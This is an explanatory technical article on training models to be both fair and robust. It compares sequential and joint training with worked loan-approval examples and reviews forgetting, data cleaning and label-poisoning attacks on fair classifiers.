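# Fairness and robustness in model training: one after the other, or both at once?

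## What do fairness and robustness mean here, and what counts as sequential or concurrent training?

Developers often want a trained model to be fair and robust as well as accurate. A model is fair, in the most common sense, if it treats groups of people alike, for example by approving similar shares of men and women. It is robust if it still works when somebody has corrupted its training data or manipulates its inputs. A developer who needs both can train for them sequentially, in separate stages, or concurrently, in a single round of training.

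Suppose a lender trains a model on its old loan files to predict which applicants will repay. For years its staff approved women less readily than men, so the files hold few women who borrowed and repaid. Somebody has also tampered with the files, so some men who repaid are now labeled "defaulted". The lender could clean the files first and then train a model under a fairness requirement. Or it could run one training procedure that gives suspect files less weight and evens out approvals at the same time. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020) claim in *FR-Train* that doing both at once works better, using a similar example of a bank with flipped labels.

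### Fairness between groups and between classes

Suppose the lender tests its model on 100 men and 100 women, and knows who would in fact repay.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and approved | 54 | 30 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, but approved | 6 | 12 |
| All approved | 60 | 42 |

*Demographic parity* holds when the model approves both groups at the same rate, regardless of what the applicants later do. Here the rates are 60% and 42%, so the demographic parity difference is 0.18, where 0 would be parity. The *disparate impact ratio* divides the lower rate by the higher, which gives 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, where 1 would be parity. The "80% rule" from the legal literature requires a ratio of at least 0.8, so this lender would fail it. When approvals are rare, the difference can be close to parity while the ratio is far from it. Rates of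 2% and 1% differ by only 0.01, but their ratio is 0.5. Papers also mix up the names. *Responsible AI Challenges in End-to-end Machine Learning* (Whang, Tae and colleagues, 2021) computes the ratio and calls it demographic parity.

*Equal opportunity* compares only the applicants who would repay. The model approves 54 of 60 such men and 30 of 40 such women, so the true-positive rates are 0.90 and 0.75, a gap of 0.15. *Equalized odds* also requires equal false-positive rates, which are the approval rates among applicants who would default. These are 6/40 = 0.15 for men and 12/60 = 0.20 for women, a gap of 0.05 in the other direction. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) expresses equalized odds as the average of the two signed gaps, which here is (0.15 − 0.05)/2 = 0.05. It is safer to look at both gaps separately,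 because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel in the average.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed, and the table supports their view. A model that predicted every repayment correctly would approve 60 men and 40 women. Its demographic parity gap would be 0.20, which is worse than the flawed model's 0.18. The flawed model narrows its gap by approving 12 women who will default. The perfect model has no gap in equalized odds or equal opportunity.

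How the measures relate is a matter of arithmetic. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, split the demographic parity difference (DPD) into three parts. With $\pi$ for the share of a group that would repay, TPR and FPR for the true- and false-positive rates, and $m$ and $w$ for men and women:

$$\text{DPD} = \pi_m(\text{TPR}_m - \text{TPR}_w) + (1-\pi_m)(\text{FPR}_m - \text{FPR}_w) + (\pi_m - \pi_w)(\text{TPR}_w - \text{FPR}_w)$$

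For the lender, the approval gap is 0.09 − 0.02 + 0.11 = 0.18. More than half of it comes from the groups' different repayment rates, and that part would remain even if the model judged both groups equally well. Rivas and Frank also prove that perfect demographic parity is compatible with an equal-opportunity gap of any size. For example, if half of each group would repay, and a lender approves exactly the men who would repay and exactly the women who would not, it approves half of each group but rejects every creditworthy woman.

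Much of the research on adversarial robustness uses "fairness" in a different sense, to mean similar accuracy for every output label. This is class-wise fairness, which *GF-Score* (2026) calls "robust fairness". In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) aimed for it on both clean and manipulated images. The image classifier they trained to resist manipulation recognised 93% of unaltered automobiles but 65% of cats. Under attack, it recognised 67% of automobiles and 17% of cats. Researchers often measure class-wise fairness by accuracy on the worst class. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), for example, reports worst-class robust accuracy next to the average.

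Xu and colleagues warn that a face-identification system might protect some ethnic communities less than others, but an experiment on cats and cars can't measure that, because they aren't groups of people. A model can be about equally accurate for each output label but not for each group of people. The lender's model, for example, is right about 84 of the 100 people who would repay and 82 of the 100 who would default, so it is nearly perfect by the class-wise standard. Yet it is right about 88 men and only 78 women. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, gives this kind of gap in accuracy between groups of people as an example of a fairness measure.

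### Corrupted training data and manipulated inputs

Robustness also covers two problems. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. In *poisoning*, the attacker inserts or alters training records, most simply by flipping labels, as in the lender's files. In *evasion*, the attacker slightly changes an input to the finished model so that the model gets it wrong. The changed input is called an *adversarial example*, such as an application form on which the applicant has adjusted a few figures to turn a refusal into an approval.

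Labels also go wrong without any attacker. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) cites error rates of 8 to 38% in several real datasets. Some remedies apply to both malicious and accidental errors. A developer can sanitise the data by removing or down-weighting suspect examples before training. The training procedure itself can also discount them, for instance by updating the model only on the examples in each batch with the lowest *loss*, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. These remedies assume that a mislabelled example fits badly with the rest, but a clever poisoner will design records that fit well. The survey concludes that no sanitisation technique adequately stops carefully designed attacks.

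Against adversarial examples the main defence is *adversarial training*, which means generating such examples against the current model and training on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss. $S$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as shifting each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the permitted change $\delta$ to each example that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the defender chooses parameters to minimize the average of these worst losses.

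For a neural network, the inner problem has no practical exact solution, so developers approximate one with *projected gradient descent* (PGD). PGD starts at the original input or a random point nearby. It calculates whether slightly increasing each number in the input would raise or lower the loss, then moves each number a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the result is outside the permitted set, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted point. This step is the "projection". After several rounds, often about ten, the altered input still looks almost the same as the original, but the model handles it badly. Developers then take an ordinary training step on the altered input with its correct label, and run a new attack on the updated model for the next batch.

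PGD finds a bad input, but not necessarily the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were very close together, which suggests that attacks of this kind rarely fall far short of the worst input. But the result also depends on the attack's settings. In training, Rivas and Frank allowed changes of up to 0.3 but gave PGD only ten steps of 0.01, so it could never move further than 0.1. They acknowledge this and used a stronger attack for testing. *Robust accuracy*, the accuracy on adversarial examples, is therefore always accuracy against a particular attack.

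The term "adversarial training" can also mislead, because some fairness papers, including *FR-Train*, use it to mean training two networks against each other, which involves no manipulated inputs.

### What people call sequential

A developer can intervene in the data, in the training or in the finished model. Fairness researchers call these pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. A 2024 review that Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite counted 123 publications on pre-processing, 212 on in-processing and 56 on post-processing. Robustness methods fall into the same categories. For example, data sanitisation is pre-processing and adversarial training is in-processing.

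*Sequential*, or staged, training handles one goal in one stage and the other in a later stage. The term covers three arrangements that have little in common technically. One is the lender's first option, which was to clean the data and then train a fair model on what remains. The model trains only once, on the cleaned data, so the fair training can't recover anything the cleaning removed by mistake.

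When two successive training phases update the same model parameters, the later phase can undo the effect of the earlier one, which is called *forgetting*. This can't happen in the same way when the first stage only cleans data. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-phase procedure for language models, though its goals are imitating sample answers and preferring the answers that people preferred, rather than fairness and robustness. Phase one takes many steps that lower the loss for the first goal. Phase two starts from the resulting parameters and takes steps that lower only the loss for the second.

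Post-processing does not change the model's parameters. Hardt and colleagues take the predictor that existing training produces and adjust its decisions by group. If the lender's model gives each applicant a score, the lender can lower the approval threshold for women until it approves 36 of the 40 who would repay. Their approval rate is then 0.90, the same as for men who would repay, which closes the equal-opportunity gap. The lower threshold may also give loans to more women who will default. A lender could first train such a model to be robust, by any method, and then set the thresholds.

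### What people call concurrent

In *concurrent*, or joint, training, both goals affect the same model updates. The simplest form minimizes a weighted sum of losses, $L_{\text{accuracy}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{fairness}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{robustness}}$, where the developer chooses the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

Training can also use a constraint, which limits unfairness instead of giving fairness a fixed weight. Rivas and Frank minimise the loss on adversarial examples, subject to the squared difference between the two groups' average scores staying below a limit $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 0.015, the average scores can differ by about 0.12. After each pass through the data, the procedure measures the squared difference again and adds any excess over $\tau$ to a multiplier, which is the weight on fairness in the next pass. If the model is within the limit, the multiplier falls, but never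 below zero. Because the constraint applies to average scores and not to approvals, a model can satisfy it and still approve the two groups at rates that differ by more than 0.12.

In *FR-Train*, Roh and colleagues train a classifier against two competing networks, called discriminators. The first predicts an applicant's sex from the classifier's predictions, and the classifier is trained to make it fail. If even the best discriminator can do no better than chance, the classifier's predictions carry no information about sex, which amounts to demographic parity. The second discriminator is for poisoning. It is trained to distinguish the training records, with the classifier's predictions attached, from a small set of records with labels known to be clean. If the classifier has learned from flipped labels, its predictions make the two sets easier to tell apart. Both discriminators' losses are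 added to the ordinary loss in a weighted sum, so the design combines competing networks with a weighted sum.

The last form is alternation, in which each step lowers only one of the two losses. Fernando and colleagues choose the loss at random before every step, picking one with probability $\lambda$ and the other otherwise. On average this equals training on the weighted sum, without having to hold both calculations in memory at once. The difference between alternation and sequential training is one of degree, because if each turn lasted ten thousand steps instead of one, the result would be two successive phases.

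Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) make much the same distinction in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*. They separate combinations that build both defences into the training objective, or redesign the algorithm around them, from combinations that apply each defence at its own stage. All four studies they list that combine group fairness with protection against poisoning are of the first kind. Staged combinations of that pair have received much less attention.

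### Comparing models on two goals

Suppose one training method gives the lender model A, with 70% robust accuracy and a demographic parity difference of 0.10, and another gives model B, with 74% and 0.18. Neither is better on both measures. A model is *Pareto-optimal* if no other available model improves on it in one goal without being worse in the other, so if A and B are the only candidates, both are Pareto-optimal. A third model with 68% and 0.12 would not be, since A is better on both measures. In experiments, the available models are generally the ones somebody trained. Rivas and Frank tried five budgets and explicitly decline to call the resulting models Pareto-optimal in any wider sense.

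To choose between A and B, the lender must decide how much robust accuracy it would give up for a smaller parity difference. *Scalarisation* expresses this trade-off by combining the goals into a single number, usually a weighted sum. Here the sum could be the robust error plus $w$ times the parity difference, where lower is better. With $w = 1$, A scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 and B scores 0.26 + 0.18 = 0.44, so A is better. With $w = 0.25$, A scores 0.325 and B scores 0.305, so B is better. They tie at $w = 0.5$, where the lender would give up half a point of robust accuracy to reduce the parity difference by one point. A model that achieves the lowest possible value of such a sum, with both weights above zero, is always Pareto-optimal. Fernando and colleagues use scalarisation to grade training methods by fixing the weights and measuring how far a method's weighted loss lies above the lowest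 attainable.

Suppose joint training produces model A and staged training produces model B, and each is better on one goal, fairness or robustness. Neither method has won, because the models make different trade-offs. Joint training wins only if it can also produce a model that beats B on one goal and matches it on the other. An experiment that reports one model per method can settle the comparison only if one model is at least as good as the other on both goals.

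## Why might training for one goal after the other lose ground?

Training in stages can lose ground either because the second stage undoes what the first achieved or because the first stage discards something the second needs. Models with one or two parameters are enough to show both problems.

### Goals that conflict

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$. The loss for the first goal is $(\theta-a)^2$ and the loss for the second is $(\theta-b)^2$, so they are lowest at $a$ and $b$ respectively. Training for the first goal moves $\theta$ to $a$. Training for the second then moves it to $b$, where it would have ended up without the first stage.

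Now put weight $\lambda$ on the first loss and $1-\lambda$ on the second. The weighted sum is lowest at $\theta=\lambda a+(1-\lambda)b$, where it equals $\lambda(1-\lambda)(a-b)^2$. At $b$ it equals $\lambda(a-b)^2$, so staged training misses the best attainable value by

$$\lambda(a-b)^2-\lambda(1-\lambda)(a-b)^2=\lambda^2(a-b)^2$$

With $a=0$, $b=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$, staged training ends at $\theta=2$ with a weighted loss of 2. The lowest possible weighted loss is 1, at $\theta=1$. Fernando and colleagues prove that this kind of gap can persist in a simplified language model however long both stages run.

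The model at $\theta=2$ is still Pareto-optimal, because no other model has as low a second loss. But it is at one extreme of the trade-off, and its excess depends on the weights. With $\lambda=0.1$ the excess is only 0.04. With $\lambda=0.9$ it is 3.24, but reversing the order reduces it to 0.04. With goals like these, a developer who has to train in stages should train for the more important goal last.

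Something similar happens in large models. Rautela, Scheinker and colleagues (2026), in *Sim+Real*, trained models of fluid flow on simulations and then on laboratory measurements. In all eight settings, the error on simulations was at least 150% higher after the second stage than after training on simulations alone. Joint training always had the best average over the two kinds of data, but staged training had the lowest error on the measurements in six of the eight settings. They report results from only one random seed.

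### Goals that one model could satisfy

Staged training can also lose ground when the goals don't conflict. For example, if the parameters are $x$ and $y$ and the losses are $(x-1)^2$ and $(x+y-2)^2$, the model $(1,1)$ brings both losses to zero.

Training starts at $(0,0)$. The first loss does not depend on $y$, so stage one changes only $x$ and reaches $(1,0)$. The second loss depends equally on $x$ and $y$, so stage two raises both by the same amount until they add up to 2. It stops at $(1.5, 0.5)$, where the first loss is back up to 0.25.

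If the developer freezes $x$ during stage two, only $y$ can change, and training reaches $(1,1)$. The failure therefore comes from leaving the first stage's result unprotected, not from training in stages. Reversing the order also happens to work here, because training on the second loss leads straight from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, generalise this example to linear models with more parameters than data. Training such a model to the end finds the solution nearest to where it started, so each stage moves the model to the nearest solution of the new goal, even if a different solution would satisfy both goals. After a single pass, the model loses the most ground on the old goal when the two goals depend on partly overlapping directions, as they do here. If the second loss depended on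 $y$ alone, stage two would not harm the first goal.

They also show that each stage moves the model closer to the joint solution or leaves it at the same distance. In the example, the distance to $(1,1)$ falls from 1.41 to 1 and then to 0.71, even though the first loss rises in the second stage. Repeating both stages once reduces the first loss to 0.0625, a quarter of its value after the first pass. If a joint solution exists, the forgetting disappears with enough repetitions, which amount to alternating slowly between the two goals.

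### What one step does to the other loss

A loss's *gradient* lists its slope with respect to each parameter. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two losses at the current parameters. A training step on the second loss subtracts $\eta g_2$ from the parameters, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The effect on the first loss is approximately

$$L_1(\theta-\eta g_2)-L_1(\theta)\approx-\eta\,g_1\cdot g_2+\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\,g_2^{\top}H_1g_2$$

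$H_1$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the first loss curves. For small steps, the first term dominates. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, $g_1\cdot g_2$ is positive and the step lowers both losses. If $g_1\cdot g_2$ is negative, the gradients conflict and the first loss rises.

In the one-parameter example at $\theta=0.5$, the gradients of the first and second losses are 1 and −3. A gradient step on the second loss with $\eta=0.01$ moves $\theta$ to 0.53 and raises the first loss from 0.25 to 0.2809. The first-order term accounts for 0.03 of the increase and the curvature term for 0.0009.

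A joint step follows $\lambda g_1+(1-\lambda)g_2$ instead. To first order, the first loss then changes by

$$-\eta\left[\lambda\|g_1\|^2+(1-\lambda)\,g_1\cdot g_2\right]$$

The squared term always pushes the first loss down, and a step on the second loss alone lacks this term. But the term doesn't guarantee that the first loss falls, as Rautela and colleagues point out. With equal weights, the bracket is −1 at $\theta=0.5$, so the first loss rises. At $\theta=1.5$ the bracket is 3, so the first loss falls. Joint training settles between these two points, at $\theta=1$.

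When stage one has converged, $g_1$ is about zero and the first-order term vanishes. The first tiny step of stage two then does almost no harm. Damage builds up with the square of the total distance moved, $\Delta$:

$$L_1(\theta_1+\Delta)-L_1(\theta_1)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H_1\Delta\le\tfrac{1}{2}\mu\|\Delta\|^2$$

Here $\theta_1$ is the model after stage one and $\mu$ is the largest curvature in any direction. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) derive this bound in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* and warn that it can be loose. In the two-parameter example, the bound is 0.5 but the actual damage is 0.25, because half of the squared distance was in $y$, which does not affect the first loss.

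They tested the idea on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, using settings that lead to flatter minima, such as dropout and a decaying learning rate. Forgetting was 1.6 when both stages used these settings and 19.4 when neither did. It was 4.8 when only stage one used them and 12.5 when only stage two did, so the settings mattered more in stage one. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that the bound is uninformative when the parameters move far, but finds that sharper curvature is associated with more forgetting.

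Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, observed this loss in a language model with seven billion parameters. When they trained it on questions that test for social bias and then on school science questions, its accuracy on the bias questions fell from 98% to 55%. When they reversed the order, the science score dropped by only one point. Training on two of their three safety tasks ended in markedly sharper minima than training on the ordinary tasks. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting, though over only six tasks.

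The forgetting was also uneven across groups. When the first task was to recognise toxic statements about 13 groups, accuracy fell most for statements about Muslims, whichever ordinary task came second. In the worst case, one group lost ten points more than the average. A later stage could therefore open a gap between groups that an overall score would not show. However, some of the bias questions also test reasoning, so the fall to 55% does not measure only the return of bias.

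The loss is milder in other cases. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), training a model to be helpful after training it to be harmless cut its margin in favour of harmless answers by 24%, but the model still preferred harmless answers more often than chance.

### Protecting the first stage

The simplest protection is to stop stage two early. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) describes how the combined loss typically falls, levels off and then rises as damage to the first task outweighs progress on the second. In the one-parameter example, stopping at $\theta=1$ gives the joint optimum. In the two-parameter example, stopping early barely helps because the path never gets close to $(1,1)$. The sum of the two losses is 0.20 at the best point along the path and 0.25 at the end of stage two. A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting, but Marek, Cho and colleagues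 found in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) that learning the new task then takes proportionally more steps.

Freezing parameters worked above because the first loss depended only on $x$, but in a neural network almost every output depends on almost every parameter. When Marek and colleagues tried LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them, it learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning. *PLATE* (2026) proposes a more selective restriction, which allows updates only in directions where the old loss curves little.

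*Replay* mixes some of the first stage's data into the second, and even small amounts can prevent much of the loss. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a reasoning model trained repeatedly on the same solutions lost 13.1 points more in later training than one trained on them once. When two of the 32 examples in every batch came from the earlier data, the difference was 1.1 points. In harsher tests, the same proportion reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), Pham, Thalanki and colleagues cut a language model's harmful outputs by up to 41% by adding well-chosen safety examples amounting to 0.05% of the fine-tuning data. Replay can also repair damage afterwards. Ung and colleagues nearly restored the lost safety scores by retraining on 5% of the safety data.

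The toy examples suggest why a little replay is sometimes enough. Replay works like a small weight on the first loss. When one model can satisfy both goals, training with any positive weight eventually reaches it, so even a weight of 1/16 leads to $(1,1)$. When the goals conflict, a weight of 1/16 moves the end point only from 2 to 1.875. A model's size can determine which case applies. Marek and colleagues nearly eliminated forgetting by replaying text that the model itself had generated, except in small models that long training had already filled close to capacity. These models couldn't learn Spanish without getting worse at English.

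A developer can also constrain the second stage directly:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_2(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_1(\theta)\le L_1(\theta_1)+\varepsilon$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the amount of first-stage performance the developer will give up. With $\varepsilon=0$, the two-parameter example ends at $(1,1)$. With $\varepsilon=1$, the one-parameter example ends at $\theta=1$, the joint optimum for equal weights. Because the first loss now limits every update, this second stage amounts to concurrent training from a good starting point.

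In *FRAPPÉ*, Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023) study a two-stage method. Stage one trains for accuracy alone. Stage two minimizes a fairness penalty plus a penalty for departing from the first model's predictions. For one family of models, which includes linear and logistic regression, they prove that the stage-two objective equals the joint objective of accuracy plus fairness, up to a constant, for any fairness penalty. With squared error, this holds because any other model's average error exceeds that of the best fit by exactly the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. If stage one has found the best fit, the second penalty can therefore replace the accuracy loss. The proof does not cover neural networks.

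### The best joint model cannot be worse

The general argument for joint training takes one line. Let $J(\theta)$ be the joint objective, such as a weighted sum of the two losses, and let $\Theta$ be the set of models that joint training searches. If the staged pipeline's final model $\theta_{\text{seq}}$ is in $\Theta$, then

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}J(\theta)\le J(\theta_{\text{seq}})$$

For any pair of goals and any kind of model, the staged model is one of the candidates joint training can choose from, so the best joint model is at least as good. But it may be no better, and several things can keep joint training from finding it in practice.

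Training may not find the minimum. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) proves that learning the best yes-or-no classifier under equalized odds is computationally intractable in general. Joint training can also be slower. In *Generative Marginalization Models* (2023), it took 80 passes through the data to converge, against 20 for two-stage training, so a developer with a fixed budget might well get a better model by training in stages. *Is Imitation All You Need?* (2023) reports that two-phase training considerably outperformed joint training when an agent had to learn control tasks from several domains. It attributes this to the losses pulling in different directions and converging at different speeds.

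Demographic parity depends on how many people in each group are approved. A tiny change in a score usually changes no approval, so training has no slope to follow, and developers use a smooth substitute instead. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show that a model can satisfy the substitute perfectly and still be unfair. Suppose a lender approves applicants with positive scores. Four men score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four women score −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average zero, which satisfies a constraint requiring equal average scores, yet the lender approves three of the men and one of the women. The extreme scores cause this mismatch, and Yao and colleagues recommend substitutes that limit their influence.

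Joint training can do worse than staged training when the weights are poorly chosen. If the developer cares about the first goal with weight 0.1 but trains with 0.5, joint training takes the one-parameter model to $\theta=1$ and misses the optimum by 0.64, while staged training misses it by 0.04. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) note that how the weights affect the resulting model's quality is poorly understood. They also show that adding a fairness penalty can produce a model even when another model would serve one group better and no group worse. Some algorithms adjust the balance between gradients during training, but the developer still has to decide how much each goal should count.

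**Overfitting.** Training minimises the objective on the training data, but the developer cares about new cases. This is a particular problem for fairness because, as *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) explains, a large network can classify every training example correctly, which leaves no gap in errors between groups for a fairness penalty to reduce. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) describes networks that were less fair on test data when trained with fairness constraints than without them. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) found that the problem depends on both the data and the training method. Woodworth and colleagues prove that simply minimising training error under a fairness constraint is statistically suboptimal. Their nearly optimal procedure combines the two approaches by training under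 an approximate fairness constraint and then correcting the resulting predictor on held-out data.

**Models outside the class.** A pipeline can end with a model outside the class that joint training searches. For example, joint training might search only linear models with one approval threshold, while post-processing can produce a model with separate thresholds for men and women, or one that sometimes decides at random. The inequality does not apply in such cases. The developer could restore it by including those models in the joint search, but that is a different and possibly harder problem.

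### What the first stage throws away

Protecting the first stage's result does not help if the first stage has discarded what the second needs. An extreme example constructed by Woodworth and colleagues can be applied to a lender. Suppose half of all applicants would repay. Men make up 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not. A clean credit record is less informative than sex. Among both men and women, 80% of those who would repay have a clean record, and so do 20% of those who would not.

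The most accurate yes-or-no rule in stage one is to approve every man and no woman. It is right 90% of the time and ignores credit records. Stage two must then achieve equalized odds using only each applicant's sex and the first decision, which here give the same information. It can only treat everyone alike, for instance by approving everybody, and is right half the time. Training for both goals from the start would have used the credit record and reached 80% accuracy with equal error rates for men and women.

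The damage occurs because stage one passes on only a yes or no for each applicant. If it passed on the best possible estimate of each applicant's chance of repaying, that estimate would still reflect the credit record, and stage two could recover the fair rule. But Woodworth and colleagues show that the failure returns when the first model is limited to a few inputs and therefore leaves out the credit record.

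In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about neural networks. Training favours simple features that suffice for the current data, so features that would help with both datasets may never form. To separate this from forgetting, they split image datasets at random into four parts, trained a network on one part after another, and kept a copy after every stage. A simple classifier with access to all four copies still did worse than one built on a network that had trained on the accumulated data. Replay made up for some of this, but only when a large share of the earlier data was stored. Storing 15% did as well as the four copies, and storing 30% closed half of the remaining gap.

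A set of saved copies differs slightly from a single network that never forgets, but a further check suggested that the difference mattered little. Hess and colleagues don't claim that the effect is as large as ordinary forgetting. It should matter less when both stages use the same records, as they often do in a fairness and robustness pipeline.

Training in sequence can also do worse when the part trained first is then frozen. *ACT-JEPA* (2025) first trained the part of a control system that interprets observations, then froze it and trained the part that chooses actions. Success rates in three environments were 27%, 0% and 23%, compared with 41%, 36% and 92% when the whole system was trained on both goals.

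One remedy is to include some of the later stage's data in the earlier stage. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, mixed small amounts of specialist text on music, chemistry or mathematics into a language model's initial training, then fine-tuned on the same text as usual. The final loss on specialist text was 0.8 to 2% lower than with fine-tuning alone, and the model retained more of its general knowledge. Replaying general text during fine-tuning did not make up the difference. When specialist text was very scarce, introducing it later in the initial training worked better, because repeating it many times led to overfitting.

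Cleaning the lender's files first carries the same risk, because a filter that removes unusual records may delete those of the few women who borrowed and repaid.

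## How does corrupted training data mislead fair training, and how can cleaning harm fairness?

Corrupted labels can do more damage to a model with a fairness requirement than to one without. Roh and colleagues illustrate this with ten loan applicants, five men and five women, ranked by a single score. The lender picks a threshold and approves everyone above it. The following order reproduces all the figures they give:

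| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | M | W | W | W | M | W | M | M | W | M |
| Would repay | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tampered label | no | no | no | no | **no** | yes | **no** | yes | yes | yes |

The attacker has changed the labels of applicants 5 and 7, both men. These are the thresholds that matter:

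| Approved | Men | Women | Disparate impact ratio | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, tampered labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3–10 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5–10 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 6–10 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A lender that cares only about accuracy approves 5–10 on the true labels. On the tampered labels, it raises the threshold by one place and approves 6–10. Its real accuracy drops from 1.0 to 0.9, and the ratio improves from 0.5 to 0.67 because it now refuses a creditworthy man. The drop in accuracy is this small partly by luck, since approving only 8–10 would fit the tampered labels equally well but reduce real accuracy to 0.7.

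A lender that insists on parity has only three thresholds to choose from, apart from refusing everybody. The best on the true labels is 3–10, with an accuracy of 0.8. On the tampered labels, the accuracy appears to be 0.6 for 3–10 and 0.8 for 9–10, so the lender switches to 9–10. It now approves two people instead of eight and turns away three men and a woman who would have repaid. Real accuracy falls to 0.6, but the ratio stays at 1.0, so a fairness check would not reveal the problem.

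Two changed labels moved the unconstrained threshold by one place and the fair one by six, because the parity requirement ruled out every threshold in between. With separate thresholds for men and women, the lender could approve men from 8 upwards and women from 6 upwards. This rule fits the tampered labels perfectly, approves two of each sex and has a real accuracy of 0.8, the same as the fair threshold on clean data. The over-correction therefore depends on which rules the lender is willing to use.

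Roh and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a model on 2,000 synthetic records using an existing method that penalises unfairness. After they flipped the labels on 10% of the training data, all in one group, the method lost more accuracy for the same level of fairness. On real datasets, both accuracy and fairness got worse.

### When corruption looks like bias

Roh and colleagues attribute the damage to fairness methods that treat poisoned records as evidence of bias and overcorrect. This is only loosely true for demographic parity, which is calculated without labels, so changing a label cannot alter a given model's gap. The corrupted labels affect training through the accuracy part of the objective, as in the example of the ten applicants.

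Equalized odds does use the labels, so corrupted labels can look like bias. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay, and a perfect model approves exactly those 100 people. Suppose 20 of the creditworthy men are relabeled as defaulters. According to the new labels, the model approves 20 of 60 male defaulters and none of the 60 female ones, a false-positive gap of 0.33. The gap comes entirely from the false labels, but fair training will push the model to close it by refusing creditworthy men or approving women who will default, and either change makes the model less accurate.

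The problem is worse for small groups, because each record counts for more. Suppose the lender has 1,000 files, and only 20 belong to women who repaid. A model that approves 18 of the 20 has a true-positive rate of 0.90 for women. If an attacker increases the data by 1%, adding ten files of women labelled "repaid" whom the model refuses, this fairness measure drops to 18/30, or 0.60.

### Attacks on fair models

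Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, built an attack on this weakness. The attacker can only choose which genuine records to add to the training set, though a stronger version can also flip their labels. It adds one record at a time, picking the one it estimates will most increase a weighted sum of the model's loss and its fairness gap. To estimate a record's effect on the gap, it calculates what the gap would be if all the added records were copies of that one. After each addition, it updates its own stand-in for the lender's model.

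They tested the attack on COMPAS, a set of US criminal records used to predict reoffending, with race as the protected attribute. The attack added records equal to 10% of the clean data. The table gives the equalized odds gap on clean test data, averaged over 100 runs. This gap is the larger of the two differences in error rates between groups.

| Training method | No attack | Random extra records | Attacker picks records | Attacker also flips labels |
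|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Gap of at most 0.1 allowed in training | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Gap of at most 0.01 allowed in training | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Exact equality by post-processing | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Under attack, the models with fairness constraints ended up less fair than the model without one, and the one with the strictest constraint was the least fair. The unconstrained model faced a version of the attack that targets only accuracy. The attack put most of its planted records in the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the less common label. The unconstrained model got nearly all of these records wrong. The fairness constraints didn't allow this, so the constrained models fitted the planted records better and the clean ones worse. When the planted records reached 20% of the clean data, the constrained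 models were hardly more accurate than always predicting the more common label.

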